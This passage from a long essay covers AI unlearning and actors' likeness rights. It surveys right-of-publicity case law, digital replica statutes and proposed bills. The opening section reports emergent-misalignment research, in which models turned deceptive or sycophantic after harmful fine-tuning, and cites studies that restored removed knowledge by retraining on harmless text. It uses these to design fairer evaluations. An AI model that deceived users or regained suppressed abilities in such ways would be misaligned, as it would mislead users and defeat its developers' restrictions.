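The same study casts doubt on whether a few harmless examples can repair a model. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, and the model still misbehaved when a prompt resembled its original coding tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 fully reversed the effect of the insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reported that their model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

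The objection is partly right. Many behaviours are probably easier to separate than Indiana Jones and Harrison Ford's face, and these experiments don't show that restricting one of them must fail. But how separable two behaviours are has to be measured for each model, and the fish recipes show that the measurement can easily miss the prompts that matter.

### Whether a restriction only needs to work in ordinary use

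Another objection is that most users aren't trying to get around the restriction. Thaker and colleagues assume that people can reach the model only through the company's service and ask honest questions. This is reasonable for a bank's chatbot, and it means that knowledge left in the weights may do no harm if it never appears in an answer. On this view, it doesn't matter that probes found Harry Potter inside the altered model. An actor might likewise not mind that a model could draw his face, as long as it never does.

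This is a good reason not to demand that a restriction withstand every possible attack, but it doesn't excuse a developer from testing associated prompts, because ordinary users type them all the time. Someone who asks for Indiana Jones usually just wants a picture of him, and someone who tells a chatbot they are bored on a fishing trip isn't attacking it. The assumption also fails if the developer releases the weights or lets customers train the model further, since Hu et al. and Yoon et al. both restored removed information with harmless text.

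### What a fair test must include

A fair test needs three kinds of prompt. Direct prompts name the target, associated prompts lead to it without naming it, and neighbouring prompts ask for something similar that the model should still provide. The table gives examples for an actor who wants his likeness removed and for the bank.

| Prompt | Removing Harrison Ford's likeness | Stopping investment recommendations | Desired result |
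|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Harrison Ford at a premiere | Which shares should I buy? | The target is absent |
| Associated | Indiana Jones in a temple | Write a sample retirement plan | The target is absent, but the rest of the request is fulfilled |
| Neighbouring | Another actor at a premiere | How does a bond differ from a share? | Nothing changes |

The associated prompts must work on the unmodified model, unlike the *Titanic* prompt for Leonardo DiCaprio. The test should also use more than one answer format, since the altered Llama 2 seemed to lack the knowledge in free-text answers but still showed it in multiple-choice ones.

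The benchmark for emergent misalignment by Domingues and colleagues is a good template for the rest of the design. It uses 3,202 items to measure eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). It leaves out items about the subject of the harmful training and records whether the model still gives coherent answers. For nearly every harmful dataset, they also train a control model on the same prompts with good answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of the extra training. They found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Similarly, if the bank's chatbot became better at explaining bonds and worse at explaining pensions, a single score for "other behaviour" could hide both changes.

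As with pictures, a score of zero means little if it is based on too few answers. Automatic graders also need checking. In the study by Li and colleagues, a language model's scores for malicious answers correlated with human scores at only about 0.6.

It also helps if the person who writes the associated prompts hasn't seen the developer's list of targets. Shostack tried "muggle" before he had read all of Eldan and Russinovich's paper. He later wrote that reading it properly would probably have discouraged him, because he would have assumed they had already removed such an obvious word.

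## How courts judge resemblance to an actor in a role

Long before image generators, American courts had to decide whether a company could use a character without using the likeness of the actor who had played it. The dispute most relevant to recasting was over two talking robots in a chain of airport bars.

### The *Cheers* robots

In the sitcom *Cheers*, set in a Boston bar, George Wendt played Norm, a fat accountant who was often out of work, and John Ratzenberger played Cliff, a know-it-all mailman. Paramount, which owned the copyright, licensed Host International to open airport bars modelled on the show's set. According to Mental Floss' *Bar Fight*, Paramount got a share of the revenue and the final say over the design. Host put two life-size robots in the bars. One was heavy and wore a rumpled suit, and the other wore a uniform much like a mailman's.

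Host asked Wendt for permission to use his likeness, and he refused. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Thinking About George Wendt, Actor and Advertising Law Icon* reports that he sued because the company went ahead anyway. According to the actors' evidence, Host then made cosmetic changes to the robots and renamed Norm "Bob" and Cliff "Hank". Paramount had advised Host to turn them into a "friendly neighborhood couple", but Host refused. That change would have removed the characters as well as the actors' likenesses, much as redirecting "Indiana Jones" to "a person" does in an image model.

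Wendt and Ratzenberger sued Host, and Paramount joined the case on Host's side. The actors conceded that they had no rights in Norm and Cliff, but they objected to the robots' physical resemblance to themselves.

The trial judge twice ruled against the actors without a trial, finding that no reasonable jury could see a likeness between them and the robots. He based the first ruling on photographs of the actors and the robots. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that ruling in *Wendt v. Host International* (1995) and told him to look at the robots themselves. He did so with both actors in the courtroom and found no similarity, except that one robot, like one of the actors, was heavier than the other.

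In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), the Ninth Circuit reversed the trial judge again. The appeals judges had also inspected the robots and thought a reasonable jury could find them sufficiently like the actors. They held that an actor doesn't lose control over the commercial use of his likeness by playing a fictional character. They also revived a claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, that customers might think the actors endorsed the bars. Wendt and Ratzenberger had testified that strangers said things like "Hey George, I just had a drink with you in Kansas City."

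The 1997 decision left a jury to decide whether the robots were likenesses, though it is sometimes described as a victory for the actors. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2000 (Hilden, 2000, *A Man and His Animatronic Robot*), and the parties later settled. We therefore don't know what a jury would have decided about the two robots, on which the judges themselves disagreed.

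### Likeness and identity

The actors relied on two rights under California law. One comes from a statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, and the other from common law, which judges develop case by case. Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state laws, explains that the common-law right is older and adds to the statutory one.

| | Statutory claim | Common-law claim |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | Identity, however the defendant evokes it |
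| Do clothes and setting count? | No, when judging a likeness | They can |
| Must the defendant have known? | Yes | No, a mistake is no defence |
| Does it cover an imitated voice? | No | Yes, in some advertisements |

If an advertiser published a picture of Indiana Jones with a stranger's face, Harrison Ford would probably lose a statutory claim, because a jury would ignore the hat and whip and compare the faces. His common-law claim could be stronger, since he could argue that the costume makes viewers think of him.

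However, the costume is part of the character, and Ford doesn't own the character's copyright. Paramount made this argument about the robots' clothes and the *Cheers* set, saying they evoked only Norm and Cliff. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether Paramount was right, because the robots' physical features were enough to let the case proceed. The 1997 decision also relied on those features, so neither ruling establishes whether an actor can object to a licensed character with the right costume but a completely different face.

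A company whose image service produced Ford's face unintentionally might avoid a statutory claim for that reason, but it couldn't use the same defence against a common-law claim.

### How little a defendant can copy

In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1974), the Ninth Circuit held that the markings on a racing driver's car might identify him, although it agreed that nobody could recognise his features. A television advertisement for Winston cigarettes used a photograph of Lothar Motschenbacher at the wheel, but his face wasn't visible. The advertisers changed his number from 11 to 71 and added a spoiler with the brand name, but kept the red body, the white pinstripe that appeared on no other car, and the unusual oval behind the number. Several viewers recognised the car and assumed that Winston sponsored it.

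The next important case, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), concerned a voice. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler for a car commercial, but her manager turned it down. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the song and didn't use Midler's name, picture or actual voice. The Ninth Circuit rejected Midler's statutory claim because the voice was Hedwig's, but allowed her common-law claim to go to trial. The court limited its holding to deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury awarded Midler $400,000, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*.

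Tom Waits won a similar case, *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, in 1992. A radio advertisement for corn chips had used an impersonator to copy his gravelly voice, but didn't use his name or a recording of him. The Ninth Circuit upheld more than $2 million in damages. Other musicians were already trying to extend the idea to guitar playing. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Carlos Santana had sued a brewer over an imitation of his playing and settled out of court, and that Chris Isaak's lawyers had objected to a car advertisement with a guitar part like one of his.

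The Ninth Circuit's *White v. Samsung Electronics America Inc* (1992) concerned a robot that resembled Vanna White, who turned letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Samsung advertised its video recorders with the robot, which wore a blond wig, a gown and jewellery and stood beside a game board like the show's. The caption referred to the longest-running game show in 2012. The advertisement didn't use White's name, voice or face. The court held that the robot was too mechanical to be her statutory likeness, but that a jury could find Samsung had used her identity. The jury later awarded her $403,000.

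The judges reasoned that each clue meant little alone but that together they could only identify White. They gave the example of a bald robot in a red basketball uniform with the number 23, dunking a ball with its tongue out, which any sports fan would take for Michael Jordan. The whip and fedora in a prompt identify Indiana Jones in the same way.

A few shared features aren't always enough to make a character someone's likeness. Filmsuits (2020) reproduces an Oklahoma opinion on a racing driver named Brill, who claimed that Lightning McQueen, the talking car in Pixar's *Cars*, was his likeness. Both his car and McQueen were red with a yellow number 95 on the side. The court rejected the claim. Unlike Motschenbacher's car, McQueen had no driver whom viewers might take for a real person.

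### Why a new name or a different nose may not help

Changing a character's name removes only one clue to the actor's identity. Host called its robots Hank and Bob, but they were still in a *Cheers* bar and dressed like Norm and Cliff. Similarly, Winston's advertisers changed the number on Motschenbacher's car, but people still recognised it.

The Ninth Circuit has not ruled out that a caricature, or a figure with only an "impressionistic resemblance" to someone, could be a statutory likeness. Even if a company altered a picture of Harrison Ford until face-recognition software no longer matched it to him, a jury could still find a likeness. The software's score could be useful evidence, but it wouldn't settle the question. In the *Cheers* case, the actors also offered a survey of people near two of the bars, and in 1997 the court told the trial court to reconsider its refusal to admit it.

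Small changes can count against the company that makes them. The 1997 judges thought a jury could infer that Host meant to exploit the actors' fame from its conduct, including the cosmetic changes it made after they refused. The Midler court asked why the agency had approached her if her voice was of no value to it. An image service that asked Ford for permission, was refused and then changed the nose in its images of him would create similar evidence of intent.

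This applies mainly to small changes. White's statutory claim failed because the robot's face was mechanical, and a similar claim over a new Indiana Jones should fail if he has a thoroughly different human face. The appeals courts in the Motschenbacher, Midler, White and *Cheers* cases decided only that the claims could continue. A company may still win such a case, but it will have to pay for a trial.

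### Actors whom the public identifies with a role

Some performers are so closely identified with a role that people use the character's name for them too. George McFarland played Spanky as a child in the *Our Gang* comedies. Decades later, Joseph Miller ran a New Jersey restaurant called Spanky McFarland's, which displayed pictures of the *Our Gang* cast. He used the name and McFarland's childhood image without McFarland's consent or a licence from the studio. In *McFarland v. Miller* (1994), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, reversed a judgment for Miller and held that an actor can have a right in a screen persona once the public can no longer separate it from the actor's own image.

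This rule favours an actor known for a single part. Ford would find it harder to claim Indiana Jones's name than McFarland did to claim Spanky's, because the public also knows Ford as Han Solo and as himself. The Third Circuit was also protecting McFarland against an outsider, so its ruling leaves open how it would have treated a restaurant with the studio's permission.

In *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979), Bela Lugosi's widow and son sued the studio for licensing merchandise that showed him as Count Dracula, whom he had played in a 1931 film. The merchandise copied Lugosi's actual features, but Universal had licensed it after his death. The California Supreme Court ruled for Universal because Lugosi's right to exploit his likeness had not passed to his heirs. California later enacted a statute that gave the heirs of dead celebrities such a right.

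Judges have used *Lugosi* on both sides of the dispute over living actors. The 1997 decision on the *Cheers* robots cites it for the rule that actors keep their rights when they play a character. But Justice Mosk, in a separate opinion in *Lugosi*, thought that even a living Lugosi couldn't have objected to products in the image of Dracula, because Dracula was only a role he had played.

### The case against broad protection

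Judge Alarcon, dissenting in part in *White*, made an argument like Mosk's. He thought the majority had confused Vanna White with her job as hostess. He noted that blond hair, a gown and jewellery were common among women in entertainment, and that the game board belonged to the show. In his view, any other hostess would remind viewers of White. He found no California decision that gave performers ownership of a role because it had made them famous.

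Judge Kozinski developed this into a broader attack in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1993), after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case. He pointed out that without the game board nobody would have thought of White, and that with it, even a monkey in a wig and gown would have brought her to mind. In his view, the court had given her an exclusive right in what she did for a living. He also argued that a parody of *Star Wars* needs a mock Han Solo, who is also a mock Harrison Ford, and that if every actor could object, the public's right to make parodies and the studio's right to license new versions would be worth very little.

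The *Cheers* case gave Kozinski a real conflict of this kind, because Host had a licence and Samsung had not. When the Ninth Circuit again refused a rehearing, he dissented in *Wendt v. Host International* (1999), and two other judges joined him. To millions of viewers, he wrote, Wendt and Ratzenberger *were* Norm and Cliff, so nobody could use the characters without evoking the actors. His argument had four main parts:

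1. Copyright gives its owner the right to make new works from a character, and federal law overrides state rights that are equivalent to copyright.
2. Actors who want control over later uses of a character can negotiate for it before they take the part.
3. California's law was stopping Host from showing a licensed work in Kansas City and Cleveland, so one state was setting the rule for others.
4. The robots were a dramatic presentation, like a play, and deserved the full protection of the First Amendment.

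He illustrated the problem with Newman, the fat mailman in the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Suppose the producers make a spin-off, Wayne Knight declines to return as Newman, and they hire another heavy actor. In a mailman's uniform, the new actor will remind viewers of Knight, and Knight can sue. To be safe, the producers would have to cast a skinny Newman and lose much of what the audience liked about the character.

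A strong argument against a right that covers anything that brings an actor to mind is that it would give the actor control over parts of the character that a writer or costume designer created. An image service could remove Harrison Ford's face from Indiana Jones and still face a claim over the hat. Even if the claim failed, the cost of a trial might persuade the service to drop the character or pay the actor.

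The argument is weaker against the court's decision about the robots. The 1995 decision had excluded clothes and setting from the statutory comparison, and the 1997 judges looked for a physical resemblance to the two actors. Under the statute, Knight would therefore have to show that the new Newman looked like him, apart from the uniform. Host could also have made a fat man and a mailman whose faces were quite different from the actors'.

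The point about negotiation applies to both sides, since Paramount could have bought the right to make robots of the actors when it hired them. Whichever side a rule favours, the other has to negotiate for the rights it wants. California courts have since developed a First Amendment defence that protects many creative works while still recognising actors' rights in their likenesses.

### When copyright overrides the actor's claim

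The Ninth Circuit rejected the copyright argument because the actors weren't trying to stop Paramount from showing *Cheers*. Their claim over the commercial use of their likenesses also required them to prove elements that a copyright claim doesn't. The judges distinguished *Fleet v. CBS* (1996), in which a California court held that actors couldn't use the right of publicity to block distribution of a film that contained their performances.

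Kozinski relied on *Baltimore Orioles v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1986), in which another federal appeals court held that baseball clubs' copyright in televised games overrode the players' publicity rights. Those broadcasts, like the film in *Fleet*, were recordings of performances, whereas Host had built new robots. A synthetic image of Ford as Indiana Jones seems closer to the robots, even if the model learned his face from film stills.

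The boundary is still uncertain. *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented to being in ad* (2026), a legal blog post, describes *Delacruz v. Roc Nation*, a July 2026 federal ruling. A professional model posed for a swimwear campaign and allegedly agreed to appear only on social media, but the company also put her on billboards. The judge held that copyright law overrode her right of publicity claim. The post's author was inclined to disagree because the photographs were for advertising from the start. The decision may help a company that reuses a photograph the model agreed to pose for, but it gives little support for creating new pictures of someone who never agreed to pose.

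*It's a Little Known Fact*, a law-review comment on the *Cheers* case, concludes that the court didn't clearly resolve the conflict and that actors might still use the right of publicity to claim characters they don't own. A company therefore has a practical reason to get permission from both the studio and the actor.

### Transformative use

California's main defence for creative works depends on whether the defendant has turned a person's likeness into something new. It comes from *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), a dispute over an artist's drawing of the Three Stooges comedy team on prints and T-shirts. The California Supreme Court asked whether the likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. In close cases, a court can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. The artist lost because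 his drawing, though skilful, was a conventional portrait that sold on the Stooges' popularity.

Two years later, the same court ruled the other way in *Winter v. DC Comics*. The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter had objected to a comic book featuring half-human, half-worm villains with similar names and features. The court held that the brothers were only raw material for a larger and very expressive story, and that a fan who wanted a picture of them wouldn't accept the comic's drawings as a substitute.

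*Kirby v. Sega of America* (2006) shows that a character can differ enough from a real person without being grotesque. The singer Kierin Kirby claimed that Sega had copied her look and catchphrase for Ulala, a dancing news reporter in a video game set in the distant future. A California appeals court found similarities but ruled for Sega because Ulala differed from Kirby in appearance and movement, and the space setting was unlike anything in Kirby's career.

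The Third Circuit applied the same test in *Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013) and reached the opposite result. A college football video game included a Rutgers quarterback with Ryan Hart's number, height, weight and general appearance, though not his name. Users could edit the character. The court held that this option wasn't enough to pass the test, because the digital Hart played football for Rutgers, as the real one had. A dissenting judge would have considered the creativity of the whole game, not just what the company had done with Hart's likeness.

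That disagreement affects how the defence would apply to AI pictures. If a user generates a realistic portrait of Ford as Indiana Jones, the likeness makes up most of the picture, as in the drawing of the Three Stooges. If a studio uses the same face for a man in the background of an original film, the whole-work approach gives it a much better defence. Letting users change the face may not protect a service, since Electronic Arts offered a similar option and still lost.

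### A drag performer in the background

The most recent of these rulings, the California Court of Appeal's *Hara v. Netflix* (2026), favours considering the work as a whole. Lance Hara, who performs in drag as Vicky Vox, sued Netflix over a background character in *Q-Force*, an animated series about gay spies. The character, who has red-orange hair and a folding fan, appears in a West Hollywood bar and never speaks. She is visible for about 20 seconds in one of the ten half-hour episodes, almost half of that time only at the edge of the picture, and for four or five seconds in a 40-second trailer.

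The trial judge had let the case continue, but on 20 March the appeals court ordered its dismissal. The appeals court agreed that the character somewhat resembled Vox and had no fantastic features like the worms' bodies, but found that Vox was one small part of a larger story and that the series' value didn't come from her fame. The brief appearance in the trailer didn't change the result. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Drag Queen's Right of Publicity Claim Against Netflix's Q-Force Rejected* (2026) called the case correctly decided.

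Vox had already lost a trademark claim over the same scene. Loeb & Loeb's *Hara v. Netflix, Inc* (2025) explains that the Ninth Circuit found the depiction relevant to the show and not explicitly misleading about who was behind it. Neither law barred the likeness, at least in a cartoon with its own story.

The 2026 opinion is unpublished, so California's rules generally prohibit courts and lawyers from citing it as authority. It also mentions some doubt about the transformative-use test. In *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018), another California appeals court wrote that the test made sense for merchandise but that judges had struggled to apply it to films and television. That case concerned a television drama, based on real events, that portrayed the actress Olivia de Havilland, and the court ruled for the programme's makers.

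Vox's best argument was that Netflix had put her in the setting where she had become well known. The California Court of Appeal answered that she was famous for hosting events and performing with her band, not for sitting in bars. It contrasted her case with two video-game cases in which digital versions of real people did what had made those people famous. Harrison Ford is famous for playing Indiana Jones, so a picture of him with the whip and fedora would be closer to those games than to *Q-Force*.

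## Digital replica laws and lawsuits over AI output

Courts heard the cases over the *Cheers* robots and the football video game under laws that legislators and judges had written without image generators in mind. Since 2024, several American states, the US Senate and the Danish government have drafted rules for computer-made imitations of real people, which most of the American texts call digital replicas. None of the current texts mentions live-action characters, so fairly small differences in wording determine whether they cover Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face.

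### Where the laws stood in early December 2026

Tennessee's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (the ELVIS Act) took effect on 1 July 2024. It gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. The state's older law mainly covered advertising, merchandise and fundraising. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap, people can now also be liable for making someone's voice or likeness available even if they have no commercial purpose.

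California has passed separate digital replica laws for performers' contracts, dead celebrities and living people. AB 2602, now the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, limits what a performer can sign away and applies to replica performances fixed from the start of 2025. The California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024) protects dead celebrities. SB 1111, which covers living people, adds digital replicas to section 3344 of the Civil Code, the statute that the *Cheers* actors used, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

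The New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025) rewrote the state's protection for dead performers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 11 December 2025, according to the law firm MSK.

No U.S. federal law yet gives people a right to control digital replicas of themselves. The Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would create one. Senators introduced the bill on 20 May, and the Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, tried to advance it on the Senate floor, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

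Denmark's deepfake reform has been delayed repeatedly. The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025) gave a start date of 31 March 2026, and IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules* (2026) gave 1 July. The government did not introduce its bill until October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), and the bill still needed parliament's approval. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year. On 7 December, Olson's *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026) described a new deepfake regime, though it isn't clear that parliament had passed the bill by then.

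### Being fooled and recognising someone

American legislators have revised how close an imitation must be to count as a digital replica. An early version of California's *AB2602* defined a digital replica as a simulation so close that a layperson couldn't readily distinguish it from the real person. Before its 2025 rewrite, New York's law had a similar test of whether "a reasonable observer would believe it is a performance by the individual".

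The later texts (California's laws, New York's new definition and the NO FAKES bill) define a digital replica partly by whether people can recognise the person. It must be a computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness" of an individual. The performance must be one that the individual did not give, or one that they gave but whose fundamental character was materially altered.

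If a picture shows Indiana Jones with what is plainly Ford's face but is labelled as AI-generated, users know that Ford didn't pose for it, so New York's old test might not have covered it. Users still recognise Ford, which is enough for the new test. New York also removed a rule that let film-makers protect themselves with a disclaimer in the credits, and the NO FAKES bill rules out disclaimers and AI labels as a defence.

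The definitions are harder to apply to a near-resemblance. A photorealistic Jones with Ford's jaw and a stranger's eyes is a highly realistic picture of a man, but perhaps not of Ford. The definitions don't make clear which kind of realism they require or how many viewers must recognise the person. Under Section 3344, a person in a photograph is identifiable if someone looking "with the naked eye can reasonably determine" who it is, but a jury must still decide the doubtful cases.

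The costume also complicates identification, because viewers might recognize Ford in a blurred picture only by the hat and whip. The definitions refer to a visual likeness, which suggests that he must be identifiable from his face and body. The Ninth Circuit read the older California statute this way when it disregarded clothes and setting in the *Cheers* case. But the new texts don't mention clothes, and a lawyer for Ford could argue that "readily identifiable" means only that people can tell who it is.

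The NO FAKES bill has one rule specifically about accidental resemblance, which excuses a publisher if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the real person either isn't publicly known or has a likeness without commercial value. A service could use this rule if its invented face for Indiana Jones happened to match an unknown person's, but not against Harrison Ford, even if the resemblance to him were accidental.

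Drawings mostly fall outside these definitions because they aren't highly realistic. A cartoon Han Solo with Ford's crooked smile would probably not be a digital replica in California or New York. Disney and OpenAI's distinction between animated characters and performers' faces therefore roughly matches the one in the statutes. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is an exception because it has no realism requirement. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether actual or simulated. It would also cover a human impersonator like the one in the Midler case.

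### An actor's face on a fictional character

None of the American texts exempts fictional characters, but they do exempt portrayals of people as themselves, under slightly different conditions. AB 1836 allows such portrayals in documentaries and in historical or biographical works, including partly fictionalised ones, unless the maker intends to pass the result off as an authentic recording and succeeds. The ELVIS Act has a similar exemption for audiovisual works, but only where the First Amendment protects the use.

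A film-maker could in principle use a computer-made Harrison Ford to play Harrison Ford in a film about the making of *Star Wars*, but couldn't rely on the same exemption to have him play Han Solo. Legislators presumably wanted to protect biography and history, which are hard to portray without a real person's likeness, whereas a new story about a fictional character can use a new actor.

Of these laws, only New York's old one explicitly mentioned fictional characters. It covered a dead performer's replica "in a scripted audiovisual work as a fictional character". The 2025 rewrite deleted these words and now covers any audiovisual work, which still includes fictional roles. At the same time, New York began to hold users of a replica liable only if they know that it is a replica and that the right holder hasn't authorised it.

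The digital replica laws that protect dead people do not cover still pictures. California's AB 1836 applies to replicas in an "expressive audiovisual work or sound recording", and it defines an audiovisual work as a series of related images. It would cover a generated video of a dead actor in an old role but not a single generated picture, although older rules on merchandise and advertising might still apply to the picture. New York's replica clause has the same limit.

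The laws on digital replicas of dead people also cover voices. James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader, died in 2024. If someone made a new animated film with a realistic copy of his voice, whoever controls his rights could claim at least $10,000 under AB 1836, unless Jones had licensed his voice for this during his lifetime or the film was a parody.

For living actors in California, SB 1111 makes a digital replica count as a likeness, but section 3344 still only prohibits knowingly using a likeness on products or to advertise or sell something. A lunchbox showing Indiana Jones with Ford's face would clearly be covered. A picture that a subscriber generates for fun is more doubtful, since Ford would have to argue that the picture is itself a product, or that the service uses his likeness to sell subscriptions.

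The Danish proposal would protect actors under two sections. According to Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*, section 65 a would prohibit publishing deepfakes of artists' performances without consent, and section 73 a would prohibit publishing deepfakes of anyone's personal, physical characteristics without consent. Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self* adds that section 73 a covers appearance and voice, lasts until 50 years after death, and exempts caricature, satire and parody unless the imitation is misinformation that could do serious harm. The Danish Ministry of Culture extended this protection to foreign nationals, so it would cover Ford.

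Section 65 a could matter for recasting, because a video model might give Indiana Jones a new face but keep the way Ford moves and talks in the films. If a Danish court treated that as an imitation of Ford's performance, changing the face wouldn't be enough to comply with the section. These details come from the 2025 draft, and the bill of October 2026 may differ.

### The user, the service and the developer

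The table compares the texts on four questions. It leaves out AB 2602, which concerns only contracts. "General-purpose developer" means a company whose model can draw almost anything, including a particular actor.

| Law or bill | Must the imitation be realistic? | Are living actors covered? | Are still pictures covered? | Is a general-purpose developer liable for offering the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
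| ELVIS Act | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AB 1836 | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| SB 1111 | No, but a realistic replica counts as a likeness | Yes | Yes, on products and in advertising | Probably not |
| New York's S. 8391 | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| NO FAKES bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Danish draft of 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not, because it prohibits publication |

AB 1836 makes anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a replica liable, even if they don't know about it. When a user asks a video service to generate a dead actor, it is unclear whether the user or the service is the producer.

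Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the U.S. Senate text of the NO FAKES bill both have special rules for tools, but they describe the person being replicated differently, which matters for characters. The ELVIS Act makes a tool's supplier liable if the tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce the likeness of a "particular, identifiable individual" without permission. The Senate text refers to a "specifically identified individual". It covers products that are designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of such a person, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for this purpose.

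Suppose a hobbyist trains a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to an image model, on stills from the Indiana Jones films and shares it online. If the file is called "Harrison Ford", it fits both the NO FAKES bill's rule and Tennessee's. If it is called "Indiana Jones" and the description never mentions Ford, the hobbyist could argue that the NO FAKES bill doesn't apply because nobody has specifically identified an individual. That argument is weaker in Tennessee, since viewers can identify Ford from the pictures. The hobbyist could still reply that the adapter's main purpose is to draw a character. A court would then have to decide whether that is a different purpose from producing Ford's likeness, when nearly every picture has his face.

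Under either text, the supplier of a general image model faces much less legal risk. The NO FAKES bill makes the supplier neither directly nor secondarily liable for replicas that others publish, unless the product meets one of the three descriptions above. Most of the legal risk therefore falls on the person who posts the picture, who is liable only if they actually know that it is an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoid finding out.

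The bill sets up a separate, complaint-based system for platforms that mainly host users' uploads. After a valid notice, a platform has to remove the replica and any later uploads that match its digital fingerprint, a code unique to that file. The bill doesn't otherwise require platforms to search for replicas. A fingerprint catches copies of one picture of Ford but not the next picture the model generates from the same prompt, because that is a new file. The bill would therefore help actors remove pictures from the internet, but it wouldn't require a developer to erase anyone from a model.

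The minimum award against a platform would be $25,000 for each work if the platform had made a good-faith effort to comply with the system. Otherwise, it would be $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 for each work. A picture would reach that limit after 150 displays.

### What actors sign away

For a company that wants a character with the original actor's face, getting the actor's consent is simpler than testing these limits. Some actors may already have consented in a contract.

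The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes the law professor Jennifer Rothman, who writes that aspiring musicians, actors and models routinely sign blanket and sometimes perpetual assignments of their publicity rights to get a part or a record deal. Tennessee permits such assignments because the General Assembly's *Property right in use of name, photograph, likeness* makes the rights "freely assignable and licensable".

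AB 2602 limits such contracts, but only slightly. Daily Journal's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence* explains that a clause is unenforceable only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The clause allows a digital replica to do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
2. It doesn't describe the intended uses of the replica with reasonable specificity.
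3. The performer had neither a lawyer nor a union whose agreement covers digital replicas.

Because of the third condition, the law mostly helps people with little bargaining power. A star with a lawyer can still be bound by a vague clause. The second condition also has an exception, which allows a broad description if the uses fit the contract and the character of the actor's recorded performance. A studio could argue that new scenes of Indiana Jones fit the character of Ford's performance better than almost anything else would.

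AB 2602's first condition, that the replica replaces work the actor would otherwise have done, may exclude image services altogether. A replica used in a sequel meets that condition, but nobody would have hired Harrison Ford to pose for a subscriber's picture of Indiana Jones eating breakfast. The law therefore probably has no effect on a clause that lets a studio license an actor's likeness for such pictures.

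An old film contract may already contain a clause like that, depending on its wording. A clause covering the actor's likeness in the role, in any medium, might permit generating new performances, but permission to use stills on posters does not obviously extend that far. Disney has contracts with many performers and still left their likenesses out of its deal with OpenAI, which suggests caution.

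The NO FAKES bill would go further than California. Living people could license their replicas but not assign the right. A licence would have to be written, signed and reasonably specific about the intended uses, and it could last no more than ten years. Union agreements that deal with digital replicas could set different terms. But where a contract already covers the conduct, the bill would impose liability only if the contract was signed after the bill became law, so it would not affect the old film contracts.

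AB 1836 and the New York statute, which cover people who have died, also preserve contracts in which those people assigned their rights while alive. The heirs of an actor who sold those rights would have few grounds to object.

### Cloned voices in court

The new statutes have not replaced older law. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two living voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, relied on a 1903 New York privacy statute. They alleged that customers on the freelance site Fiverr paid them for recordings and assured them that the use would be limited. The customers turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated speech. According to the complaint, Lovo then sold clones of the two voices under the invented names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

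In July 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. Copyright in a sound recording protects only that recording, so a new recording that merely imitates the voice doesn't infringe it. But the judge let the actors proceed with claims under the privacy statute and New York's consumer-protection law.

This resembles the *Cheers* case, in which Host renamed the robots and still faced a claim. It also shows why performers are interested in digital replica laws, since copyright gave Lehrman and Sage almost no protection against the imitation itself. The case is less useful for questions about characters, because neither actor's complaint involved a role. Lovo was also selling two particular voices, whereas an image service that happens to produce Ford's face for "Indiana Jones" is selling a general tool.

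New York has also passed a law requiring disclosure of synthetic performers, meaning computer-made people, in advertisements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York State of Mind*, 2026). An advertiser with a licence for Indiana Jones could avoid Harrison Ford's likeness by giving the character an invented face, but might then have to disclose that the man in the advertisement isn't real.

### British performers

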